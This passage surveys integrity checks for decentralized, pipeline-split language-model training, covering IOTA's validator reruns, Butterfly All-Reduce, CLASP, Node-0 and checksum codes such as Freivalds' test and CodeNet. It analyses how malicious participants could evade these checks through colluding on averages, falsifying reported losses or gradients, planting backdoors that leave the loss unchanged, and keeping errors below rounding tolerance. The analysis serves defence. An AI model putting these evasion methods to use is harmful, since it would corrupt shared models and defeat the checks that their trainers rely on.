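Each Covenant participant needed at least eight B200 GPUs. The model's weights alone take up 144 gigabytes. *Orion-100B*, a Macrocosmos report by Cruz, puts the cost at about $50 an hour and argues that almost nobody can take part on those terms. Macrocosmos' *Why IOTA is different* says that for models above 100 billion parameters, each participant would need "practically a data centre".

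### Repeating a worker's training in secret

Macrocosmos runs IOTA, a network that splits a model into pipeline stages and pays strangers, called *miners*, in cryptocurrency to train them. Several miners hold each stage, and a central *orchestrator* coordinates their work. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposes three checks, the first of which repeats a miner's work.

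A validator picks a miner at random and copies its weights and optimizer state when the miners synchronize. It then processes the same inputs as the miner, which does not know that anyone is watching. Because the validator repeats only one stage, it can use a single GPU. It compares each of its results, $v$, with the miner's result, $u$, by *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

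The value is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The validator then compares its weights and optimizer state with those the miner uploaded. A miner that passes earns credit in proportion to the work it has processed.

This check covers real training work, unlike a SCOUT replay, so a miner cannot recognize it and behave honestly only during checks. It also clears honest miners that received false activations.

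Cosine similarity allows for small differences, which can arise if the validator or the miner skips a batch. But it ignores length, so if the correct activation is (3, 4) and a miner sends (30, 40), the similarity is still exactly 1. Small changes of direction also barely lower it. An error at right angles to the correct vector and 10% as long gives a similarity of 0.995. The validator would have to compare lengths and set a strict threshold to catch both kinds of change.

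According to *Validating*, Macrocosmos' guide for validator operators, checking one miner could take up to an hour. At that rate, ten validators sharing 200 miners would check each one about once every 20 hours, which is too slow to catch the fast-acting attacks that Dolatabadi and colleagues warn of. A miner that fails the check loses its pay, which should discourage people who want to collect tokens without doing the work but is a weak deterrent for someone who joined to damage the model.

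### Two workers for every average

Miners at the same stage train separately for a while and then average their weights. In *Butterfly All-Reduce*, the second check from Quinque and colleagues, two miners compute each piece of the average. A stage with $N$ miners has $N(N-1)/2$ possible pairs, so the software cuts the weights into that many pieces and assigns one to each pair. Both miners in a pair download every miner's version of their piece, average the versions and upload the result.

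With three miners, there are three pieces, and each pair of miners averages one. Miners 1 and 2 average the first, miners 1 and 3 the second, and miners 2 and 3 the third. If miner 3 uploads false averages, its results disagree with miner 1's on the second piece and miner 2's on the third, while miners 1 and 2 agree on the first. This pattern points to miner 3. Quinque and colleagues illustrate this with 50 miners, ten of them deceptive, and the ten stand out clearly in a chart of which miners agree with each other.

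The duplication also helps when miners crash, since a piece is lost only if both miners holding it fail. If five of 50 miners drop out, 10 of the 1,225 pieces are lost, so more than 99% of the weights survive.

Two colluding miners could agree on a false average for the piece they share. Quinque and colleagues argue that miners cannot collude because each knows only its own assignments, but two miners that compared their lists would find the shared piece. Ten colluders among 50 miners would control only 45 pieces, or 3.7% of the stage's weights.

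A more serious limitation is that the check covers only the averaging, not the values being averaged. Suppose three miners should all have a certain weight close to 2. Two upload 2.0 and 2.1, and the third uploads −10. Both miners responsible for that piece calculate an average of −1.97. Because their answers match, the check doesn't detect the bad upload.

Quinque and colleagues note that miners could use an outlier-resistant rule instead of the average. The miners at each stage would then form a peer group with robust aggregation, but this fails if false values from another stage have corrupted most of their weights.

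### Tracing high losses to a worker

The third proposal, CLASP (Contribution Loss Assessment via Sampling of Pathways), tries to identify the miner whose activations harm the model. The orchestrator sends each sample through one randomly chosen miner per stage and records the path and the loss. For miner $i$, let $S_i$ be the set of samples it helped process and $\ell_k$ the loss on sample $k$. Its average loss is

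$$\bar{\ell}_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{k \in S_i} \ell_k$$

Validators look for miners with unusually high averages.

Take two stages with two workers each, A1 and A2 followed by B1 and B2. B2 is bad and raises the loss from 4.50 to 4.95 whenever it is on the path. Ignoring random variation, the four paths give these losses:

| | B1 | B2 | Average for the A worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 4.725 |
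| A2 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 4.725 |
| Average for the B worker | 4.50 | 4.95 | |

B2 has the highest average loss. It raises the average of both A workers equally. B1 has the lowest average because none of its samples pass through B2. This comparison depends on the paths being random. If A1 always sent its results to B1 and A2 always sent its to B2, then A2 and B2 would both average 4.95, and no one could tell from the losses which was at fault.

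Quinque and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with five layers and five miners per layer. The program drew each loss from a normal distribution instead of training a model. The distribution had a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the program raised both by 10% if the path included a bad miner. The bad miners stood out clearly. Quinque and colleagues expect real attacks to raise the loss by much more than 10%.

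The simulation confirms the arithmetic of CLASP, but it assumes that every attack raises the loss. How much the loss rises matters a great deal. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss and $\delta$ is the difference between a bad miner and an honest one in the same layer, a gap of three standard errors takes roughly

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{3\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

samples per miner. With the simulation's values, $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.45$, about four samples are enough. If the bad miner raised the loss by only 0.001, it would take about 720,000.

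CLASP also assumes that the reported losses are true and that miners in different layers do not collude. The first assumption is vulnerable because miners in the last layer compute the losses. In the example, suppose that B2 processes its samples correctly but reports a loss of 5.50 for samples from A1 and 3.50 for samples from A2, when both should be 4.50. A1 then averages 5.00 and A2 averages 4.00, while both B workers average 4.50, so A1 appears to be at fault even though B2 lied.

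To prevent this, Quinque and colleagues suggest spot-checking the losses often, or having the last miners submit their highest-scoring predictions so that validators can recalculate the loss. For the second assumption, they argue that miners see only activations from adjacent layers and so cannot coordinate reliably. But one person could register several miners, or miners could communicate outside the network.

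### Attacks that leave the loss unchanged

Nobody has published a test of whether CLASP can detect a worker whose attack does not affect ordinary losses, but the formula suggests that it cannot. If a backdoored stage handles ordinary text as well as an honest one, $\delta$ is zero and no number of samples will reveal the difference. A less carefully made backdoor might raise the loss slightly. The validators would then have to gather enough samples before the miners at that stage averaged their weights, because afterwards all of those miners would hold part of the change.

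False activation gradients would probably go undetected too. The last stage computes a sample's loss before the backward pass begins, so a worker that computes its activation correctly and then returns a false gradient does not change the loss recorded for that sample. The harm appears later, in the weights of the earlier stages. With random paths, the false gradients reach all the workers at those stages about equally, so the loss would rise across the network without showing which worker was the attacker.

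Secret reruns would work better against this attack because they cover the backward pass. They could also catch edited weights if the edit happens while a validator is monitoring and is large enough to exceed the permitted difference.

### What IOTA uses now

Because CLASP was still a research project, Quinque and colleagues left it out of IOTA's first release in June 2025. According to the validator guide, it would be added "soon". The network's current scoring rules, in Macrocosmos' *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, mention neither CLASP nor secret reruns. The same rules appear in Macrocosmos' *Subnet 1 Apex*, a larger documentation collection that cites research from October 2026.

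Under the IOTA rules, validators score only the activations from the forward pass. They check whether a miner's outputs are consistent over time, agree with those of its peers, have the expected structure and show no signs of repetition or shortcuts. SENTINEL takes a similar approach but also inspects activation gradients. The IOTA rules explicitly exclude backward work from the score, so a miner could apparently send correct activations and false gradients without losing any pay. However, Macrocosmos describes the scoring only in outline, and the software may contain other checks.

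The operator of each run can remove the lowest-scoring miners, remove those scoring below a threshold, or keep everyone. Macrocosmos' *Auditor Payout System* shows that IOTA's public "auditor" service explains why the network rented particular GPUs. The service does not check the GPUs' calculations.

### Orion-100B

In 2026, Macrocosmos used IOTA's technology to train Orion-100B, a model with 100 billion parameters, for about two days. The run had 16 pipeline stages and three workers per stage, each with one A100 GPU, spread over five data centres in the United States. Cruz puts the price at $1.25 an hour per GPU, or $20 an hour for a complete replica. Joining with one GPU is therefore 40 times cheaper than joining Covenant-72B, although 16 A100s do much less work per hour than eight B200s.

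Cruz describes no check on whether the workers' activations or gradients were correct. The company rented the GPUs itself, and the report lists opening such runs to untrusted participants as future work. Orion-100B is therefore evidence that a large split model can train over the internet, but not that it can do so with untrusted participants. IOTA's first public run, a 15-billion-parameter model in five stages, collapsed almost immediately in June 2025, which Cruz blames on a combination of overload and "adversarial attacks". Macrocosmos runs a public training network, Train at Home, but not for models of Orion's size.

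Three workers per stage would also be too few for Krum's guarantee. A median could withstand one false update among three, but Orion-100B sent data along varying paths, so a single corrupt worker could leave most honest workers' updates partly wrong, as with the random routes in *Agora*.

### Pluralis' public run

Pluralis Research went further in opening a split model to the public with Node-0, a run that trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model for more than three weeks with 303 active participants and over 1,700 consumer GPUs. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) describes the run and acknowledges that some participants might send random gradients to save work.

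The only integrity check Snewin describes is a "weak form of verification" of the participants' code. This could stop people from running a modified program, but a defective GPU running the correct program would pass. An attacker who controlled the machine might also be able to change values after the program computes them. Snewin leaves Byzantine-tolerant optimization and checks on individual stages for later. Node-0 removed workers that failed to average their gradients twice in a row, but this tested their reliability.

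Node-0 also shows why checks that work in a data centre may be hard to use on the open internet. Connections failed so often that some workers averaged with only 10% of their peers. Training continued, but the weights of workers at the same stage drifted apart. Occasionally averaging some of the weights limited the drift, but two honest workers could still produce different outputs from the same input. A validator repeating a worker's calculation would therefore need that worker's weights, and an attacker could supply altered ones.

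## Can error-correcting codes add redundancy inside a split layer?

Checking a worker by repeating its calculation takes as much computation as the original. Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in a transformer, can be checked with much less computation. An *error-correcting code* adds a few extra numbers, each calculated from several of the originals, so that if an original changes, it no longer matches the extras. This works for both the entries of one matrix and the outputs of several workers that share a layer.

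### Checksums for a matrix product

Huang and Abraham introduced *algorithm-based fault tolerance* in 1984. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, uses a version that calculates the sum of each row of a product in two ways. If $C = AB$ and $e$ is a column of ones, then in exact arithmetic

$$Ce = A(Be)$$

The right-hand side does not use $C$, so it provides an independent check. Take the product

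$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of $B$ add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying $A$ by the column vector of these sums gives 41 and 93, which are also the row sums of $C$. If a defective chip returned 57 instead of 50, the second row of $C$ would add up to 100 instead of 93, and the check would fail.

The failed check identifies the row but not the column. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes a second checksum that counts the first column once, the second column twice, and so on. For the second row it should be 143, but the wrong entry makes it 157. That difference of 14 is twice the difference of 7 in the plain sum, so the error is in column 2. Subtracting 7 from that entry corrects it. This works only if the row has a single wrong entry.

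Fixed checksums offer little protection against an attacker. Changing the second row from (43, 50) to (36, 57) leaves its sum at 93. The weighted checksum would detect this change, but errors of 1, −2 and 1 in a three-column row cancel in both sums. An attacker who knows the weights can always find errors that cancel if the matrix has more columns than checksums.

### Freivalds' random test

Freivalds' test, which dates from the 1970s, prevents this by choosing the weights at random after the machine has delivered $C$. In one version, the checker fills a column $r$ with random signs, +1 or −1, and tests whether

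$$Cr = A(Br)$$

Suppose the errors in a row are −7 and 7. They cancel if the two signs are equal, but if the signs differ, the test shows a discrepancy of 14. The attacker has a 50% chance of escaping detection, and no other error pattern does better, because if the entry in column $j$ is wrong, at most one of the two signs for that column can make the row's discrepancy zero for any choice of the other signs. The chance of passing 20 independent tests is below one in a million.

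For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, one run of Freivalds' test takes about 50 million multiply-and-add operations, compared with 69 billion for repeating the multiplication. The checker needs both $A$ and $B$, so in tensor parallelism the natural candidate is a peer in another replica. That peer would have to receive the worker's full output to run the test, whereas with a replay it could compare a short hash.

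Neither Freivalds' test nor a fixed checksum would reveal that the weights themselves were already wrong.

### One spare worker for eight

A code can also protect against the loss or corruption of a whole worker's output. In a tensor-parallel feed-forward block, worker $i$ multiplies the shared input $X$ by its columns of the first weight matrix, $A_i$. A ninth worker could hold the sum of the eight shards, which is no bigger than one shard. Its output must equal the sum of the others':

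$$X\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i\Big) = \sum_{i=1}^{8} XA_i$$

This adds one eighth to the computation for this multiplication, where a second copy of every shard would double it.

In the earlier two-worker example, the workers multiply the input (1, 2) by the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and get 1 and 2. A spare worker with the column (1, 1) computes 3. If worker 2 reports −2, the two outputs add up to −1 instead of 3, so at least one output is wrong. The mismatch doesn't show which one, because a false output from worker 1 or the spare could also cause it.

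A second spare can locate the error. It holds the first shard plus twice the second, and so on, so its output here is 5. The reported outputs give $1 + 2 \times (-2) = -3$. The plain sum is therefore 4 too low and the weighted sum is 8 too low. The second error is twice the first, which matches worker 2's weight, so worker 2's output is 4 too low. In general, correcting $f$ false outputs takes $2f$ spares with suitable weights. In exact arithmetic, the guarantee also covers deliberate errors, because each attacker can falsify only its own output.

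The workers would have to exchange results that normally stay local. With eight workers and an inner layer four times as wide as the input, each worker's output is half the size of the block's final output, so summing them takes about half as much traffic as the usual all-reduce. A malicious worker could also report the correct $XA_i$ for the check and then continue with a different value, so the next multiplication would need a check too.

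### Why nonlinear functions and Adam break the code

The nonlinear function between the two multiplications breaks the checksum. Suppose two workers compute 3 and −2, and the spare correctly computes their sum, 1. ReLU turns the workers' outputs into 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but leaves the spare's output at 1. The workers therefore have to check their results before every nonlinear function and encode them again afterwards.

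The second multiplication causes another problem, because each worker multiplies its own input $Y_i$ by its own shard $B_i$. A spare that held $B_1 + B_2$ and received $Y_1 + Y_2$ would compute

$$(Y_1+Y_2)(B_1+B_2) = Y_1B_1 + Y_2B_2 + Y_1B_2 + Y_2B_1$$

The last two terms do not belong in the layer's output.

Updating the weights can break the code too. Plain gradient descent subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient, so the sum of the updated shards equals the updated sum. The optimizer *Adam*, which is common in language-model training, also divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's past gradients. In its first step, every weight moves by about the same distance, however large its gradient is. With a step size of 0.01, two workers and a spare would get these weights:

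| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Sum of both | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the update | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Weight after gradient descent | 2.99 | 3.97 | 6.96 | 6.96 |
| Weight after Adam's first step | 2.99 | 3.99 | 6.98 | 6.99 |

The workers could rebuild the spare's weights by adding up their shards after each update. This should add little overhead if one update covers millions of tokens, and it would be enough for accidental faults. But a malicious worker could supply altered weights, and the rebuilt sum would match them. Under gradient descent, the spare can instead update its own weights from the correct coded gradients, so a secret edit to a worker's weights would show up at the next check.

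### A guarantee for simpler models

Data, Song and Diggavi (2019) prove in *Data Encoding for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization* that coding gives a full guarantee against attackers for generalized linear models, even when each worker updates different parameters. These models, such as linear and logistic regression, base each prediction on a single weighted sum of the input features. The proof covers coordinate descent, which updates a few parameters at a time.

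In the unprotected version, worker $i$ holds some columns of the data table, $X_i$, and the matching parameters, $w_i$. A trusted master adds up the products $X_iw_i$ to get $Xw$. It then calculates how the loss would change with each prediction and sends the result to the workers, which use it to update their parameters. A corrupt worker can shift $Xw$ by any amount, just as it can in a tensor-parallel sum.

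Data and colleagues replace every block of $n - 2f$ parameters with $n$ coded numbers, one for each of the $n$ workers. With 15 workers, five of them corrupt, each block of five parameters becomes 15 numbers. The master can recover the five parameters even if five of the 15 numbers are false. The scheme also encodes the data once, before training starts. Each iteration then has two rounds:

1. The master broadcasts the latest change in the parameters. Each worker multiplies it by its coded data and returns the result. The master corrects the false answers, updates $Xw$ and calculates the derivatives of the loss.
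2. The master broadcasts these derivatives and chooses which parameters to update. Each worker updates its coded parameters and returns them. The master corrects the false answers again and recovers the true parameters.

This method tolerates any number of Byzantine workers below half, the theoretical maximum, even if they collude. Its guarantee, unlike Krum's, doesn't depend on how noisy the data are, because the master recovers the exact update.

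The total storage is about $2n/(n-2f)$ times the size of the data. If a third of the workers are corrupt, this factor is 6, and each worker's computation grows roughly threefold. With 1,000 workers, 100 of them corrupt, the storage factor is 2.5, whereas DRACO needs 201 copies of each data point. The advantage shrinks as the corrupt share approaches half. With three workers, one of them corrupt, each block contains a single parameter, so every worker holds a scaled copy of that parameter.

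The guarantee does not carry over to a deep network. The trusted master performs the model's only nonlinear step, and the data table it encodes never changes. A deep network has nonlinear steps in every layer, and its activations and weights keep changing.

### CodeNet

*CodeNet* (Dutta, Bai and colleagues, 2019) handles the nonlinear steps of a neural network by coding each matrix product separately. It divides every weight matrix among a grid of workers and adds spare rows and columns to the grid. The workers in each row sum their partial results, which avoids the unwanted cross terms, and the code compares the totals of different rows. The spare columns serve the same purpose in the backward pass.

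A grid might have two ordinary rows whose correct outputs are 4 and 7, a spare row that computes their sum, 11, and another that computes their difference, −3. If the second row returns −7 instead of 7, the four outputs are 4, −7, 11 and −3. The only three that are consistent with each other are 4, 11 and −3, since $2 \times 4 = 11 - 3$. The second output must therefore be wrong, and its correct value is $11 - 4 = 7$.

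For a grid of $p$ rows and $q$ columns, correcting $f$ errors takes

$$pq + 2f(p+q)$$

workers in total. An 8-by-8 grid needs 96 workers to correct one error, compared with 192 for three full copies and a majority vote. Tensor-parallel groups are usually much smaller, so they would save less. Eight workers in a 4-by-2 grid would need 20, against 24 for three copies, and a 2-by-2 grid needs 12, which is no saving at all.

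Dutta and colleagues train on one example at a time with plain gradient descent. The update to a weight matrix is then the outer product of two vectors, and the workers encode these vectors to keep the spare weights correct. Re-encoding the whole matrix would take about as much work as multiplying it by a vector, so avoiding that step matters much more than it would with large batches.

They tested CodeNet on a three-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits. Each worker had a 0.03% chance of an artificial error in each of the heavy calculations. The table shows the results after 2,000 training iterations:

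| Method | Workers | Time in seconds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40 | 730 | Below 50% |
| Two copies | 40 | 14,140 | 89% |
| CodeNet | 38 | 2,322 | 89% |

CodeNet was six times as fast as using two copies. Two copies can detect an error but not correct it, so training had to return to a saved version each time an error was detected. Three copies would have been a fairer comparison, since a majority vote could also correct errors. CodeNet still took three times as long as unprotected training.

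The experiment used random errors, but the code can correct any errors, deliberate or not, if no more than $f$ outputs are wrong. One version of the analysis allows these worst-case errors but assumes that encoding, decoding and the nonlinear functions are error-free. The other version allows errors in those steps too, but assumes that errors are random and that two short verification steps never fail. Random errors are almost never consistent with each other, so CodeNet can detect when there are too many to correct.

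Attackers can make their errors agree. In the example, suppose attackers control the second and third rows and return −7 and −3. The four outputs are then 4, −7, −3 and −3. The first three are consistent, since $4 - 7 = -3$, so the decoder accepts the false −7 and treats the correct fourth output as the error.

### Checksums in transformers

More recent work applies checksums to transformers, mainly within a single chip. *ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) protects the matrix multiplications in attention, which account for more than 99% of attention's computation. The researchers inserted errors into the language models BERT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa. Without protection, a single infinite value made the loss NaN in 55–100% of cases, depending on the model and the matrix, and training could not continue.

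Ordinary error correction also fails on infinite values, because it locates an error by dividing one checksum difference by another, and the result is no longer a valid position. Liang and colleagues treat these values separately. Their method detected and corrected every infinite, NaN and near-infinite error and slowed training by 7% on average. They did not aim to catch smaller errors, which training usually survives.

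Other studies report similar overheads, although they measure different things. Gao and colleagues report an average overhead of 12% for protected matrix multiplication on Huawei's Ascend 910B chip, compared with more than 200% for repeating the work. *FT-Transformer* (2025) reports an average of 13.9% for protected attention. In simulations of Transformer models, detecting errors had an overhead of 4.7% and correcting them 9.1%.

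Checksums can sometimes cover nonlinear functions within one chip. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) describes a single checksum for the whole attention calculation, including the softmax function that turns scores into proportions. The checksum adds 5.3% to the area of a specialized chip and less than 1.9% to its energy use.

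*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), which studies inference rather than training, notes that adding checksums to existing software would mean changing many GPU programs by hand, and that the checks require extra memory access. It proposes protecting only selected operations, because transformer layers can correct some errors themselves.

### Errors that look like rounding

A checksum needs a tolerance because computers round their results. Between 256 and 512, the bfloat16 format can store only even numbers. If a row has two outputs that should both be 257, the chip stores each as 256. The stored row adds up to 512, but a more precise checksum gives 514. A check for exact equality would therefore flag a healthy chip.

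The traditional formula for the tolerance works only if the number of products in each sum, multiplied by the relative rounding error, is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, this figure is about 0.0005 in 32-bit precision but about 32 in bfloat16. Khosla therefore measured about 80 million row sums on a healthy GPU and set a threshold that should cause one false alarm per million matrix multiplications. The table shows how often the check then detected bits that Khosla had flipped in the output:

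| Part of the number | One bit flipped | Four bits flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent, upper half | 83% | 100% |
| Exponent, lower half | 69% | 98% |
| Sign | 78% | 100% |
| Digits, upper four bits | 5% | 12% |
| Digits, lowest three bits | 0% | 0% |

The check caught 76% of single exponent flips, below the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. One likely reason is that a flip can shrink an output almost to zero, a change no bigger than the output itself. Gao and colleagues, using different matrices and thresholds, detected 100% of flips in the four highest exponent bits. For accidental faults, missing errors in the lowest digits may not matter much, since Altenbernd and colleagues found that only exponent flips measurably changed the loss of their small model.

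Real defects were harder to detect than artificial ones. According to Khosla, checksums in 32-bit precision failed to flag corruption on 14 of the 15 defective servers that Ma and colleagues studied, because the errors were small enough to be mistaken for rounding error. Some of those servers may have made no errors during the test, since three had made none in the block-level comparison.

GPUs usually add up products in 32-bit precision and round only the final result. Gao and colleagues find that checking inside the chip, before this rounding, makes the tolerance about a thousand times smaller. But an attacker who controls the machine also controls any check that runs on it and can report that everything matched. To be equally precise, a check on another machine would need the unrounded outputs, and sending them in 32-bit precision would double the traffic.

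An attacker can also keep errors just below the tolerance. For the matrices in Khosla's test, the tolerance is about 13 in a row's sum, while a typical output is about 21 in size. The attacker could change one output in every row by half its usual size undetected, or make much larger changes that cancel in the sum. Freivalds' random signs would expose most cancelling errors. With a similar tolerance, repeated random tests would limit the undetected error to roughly 1% of each row's norm, but an attacker could add that much in every layer and at every step.
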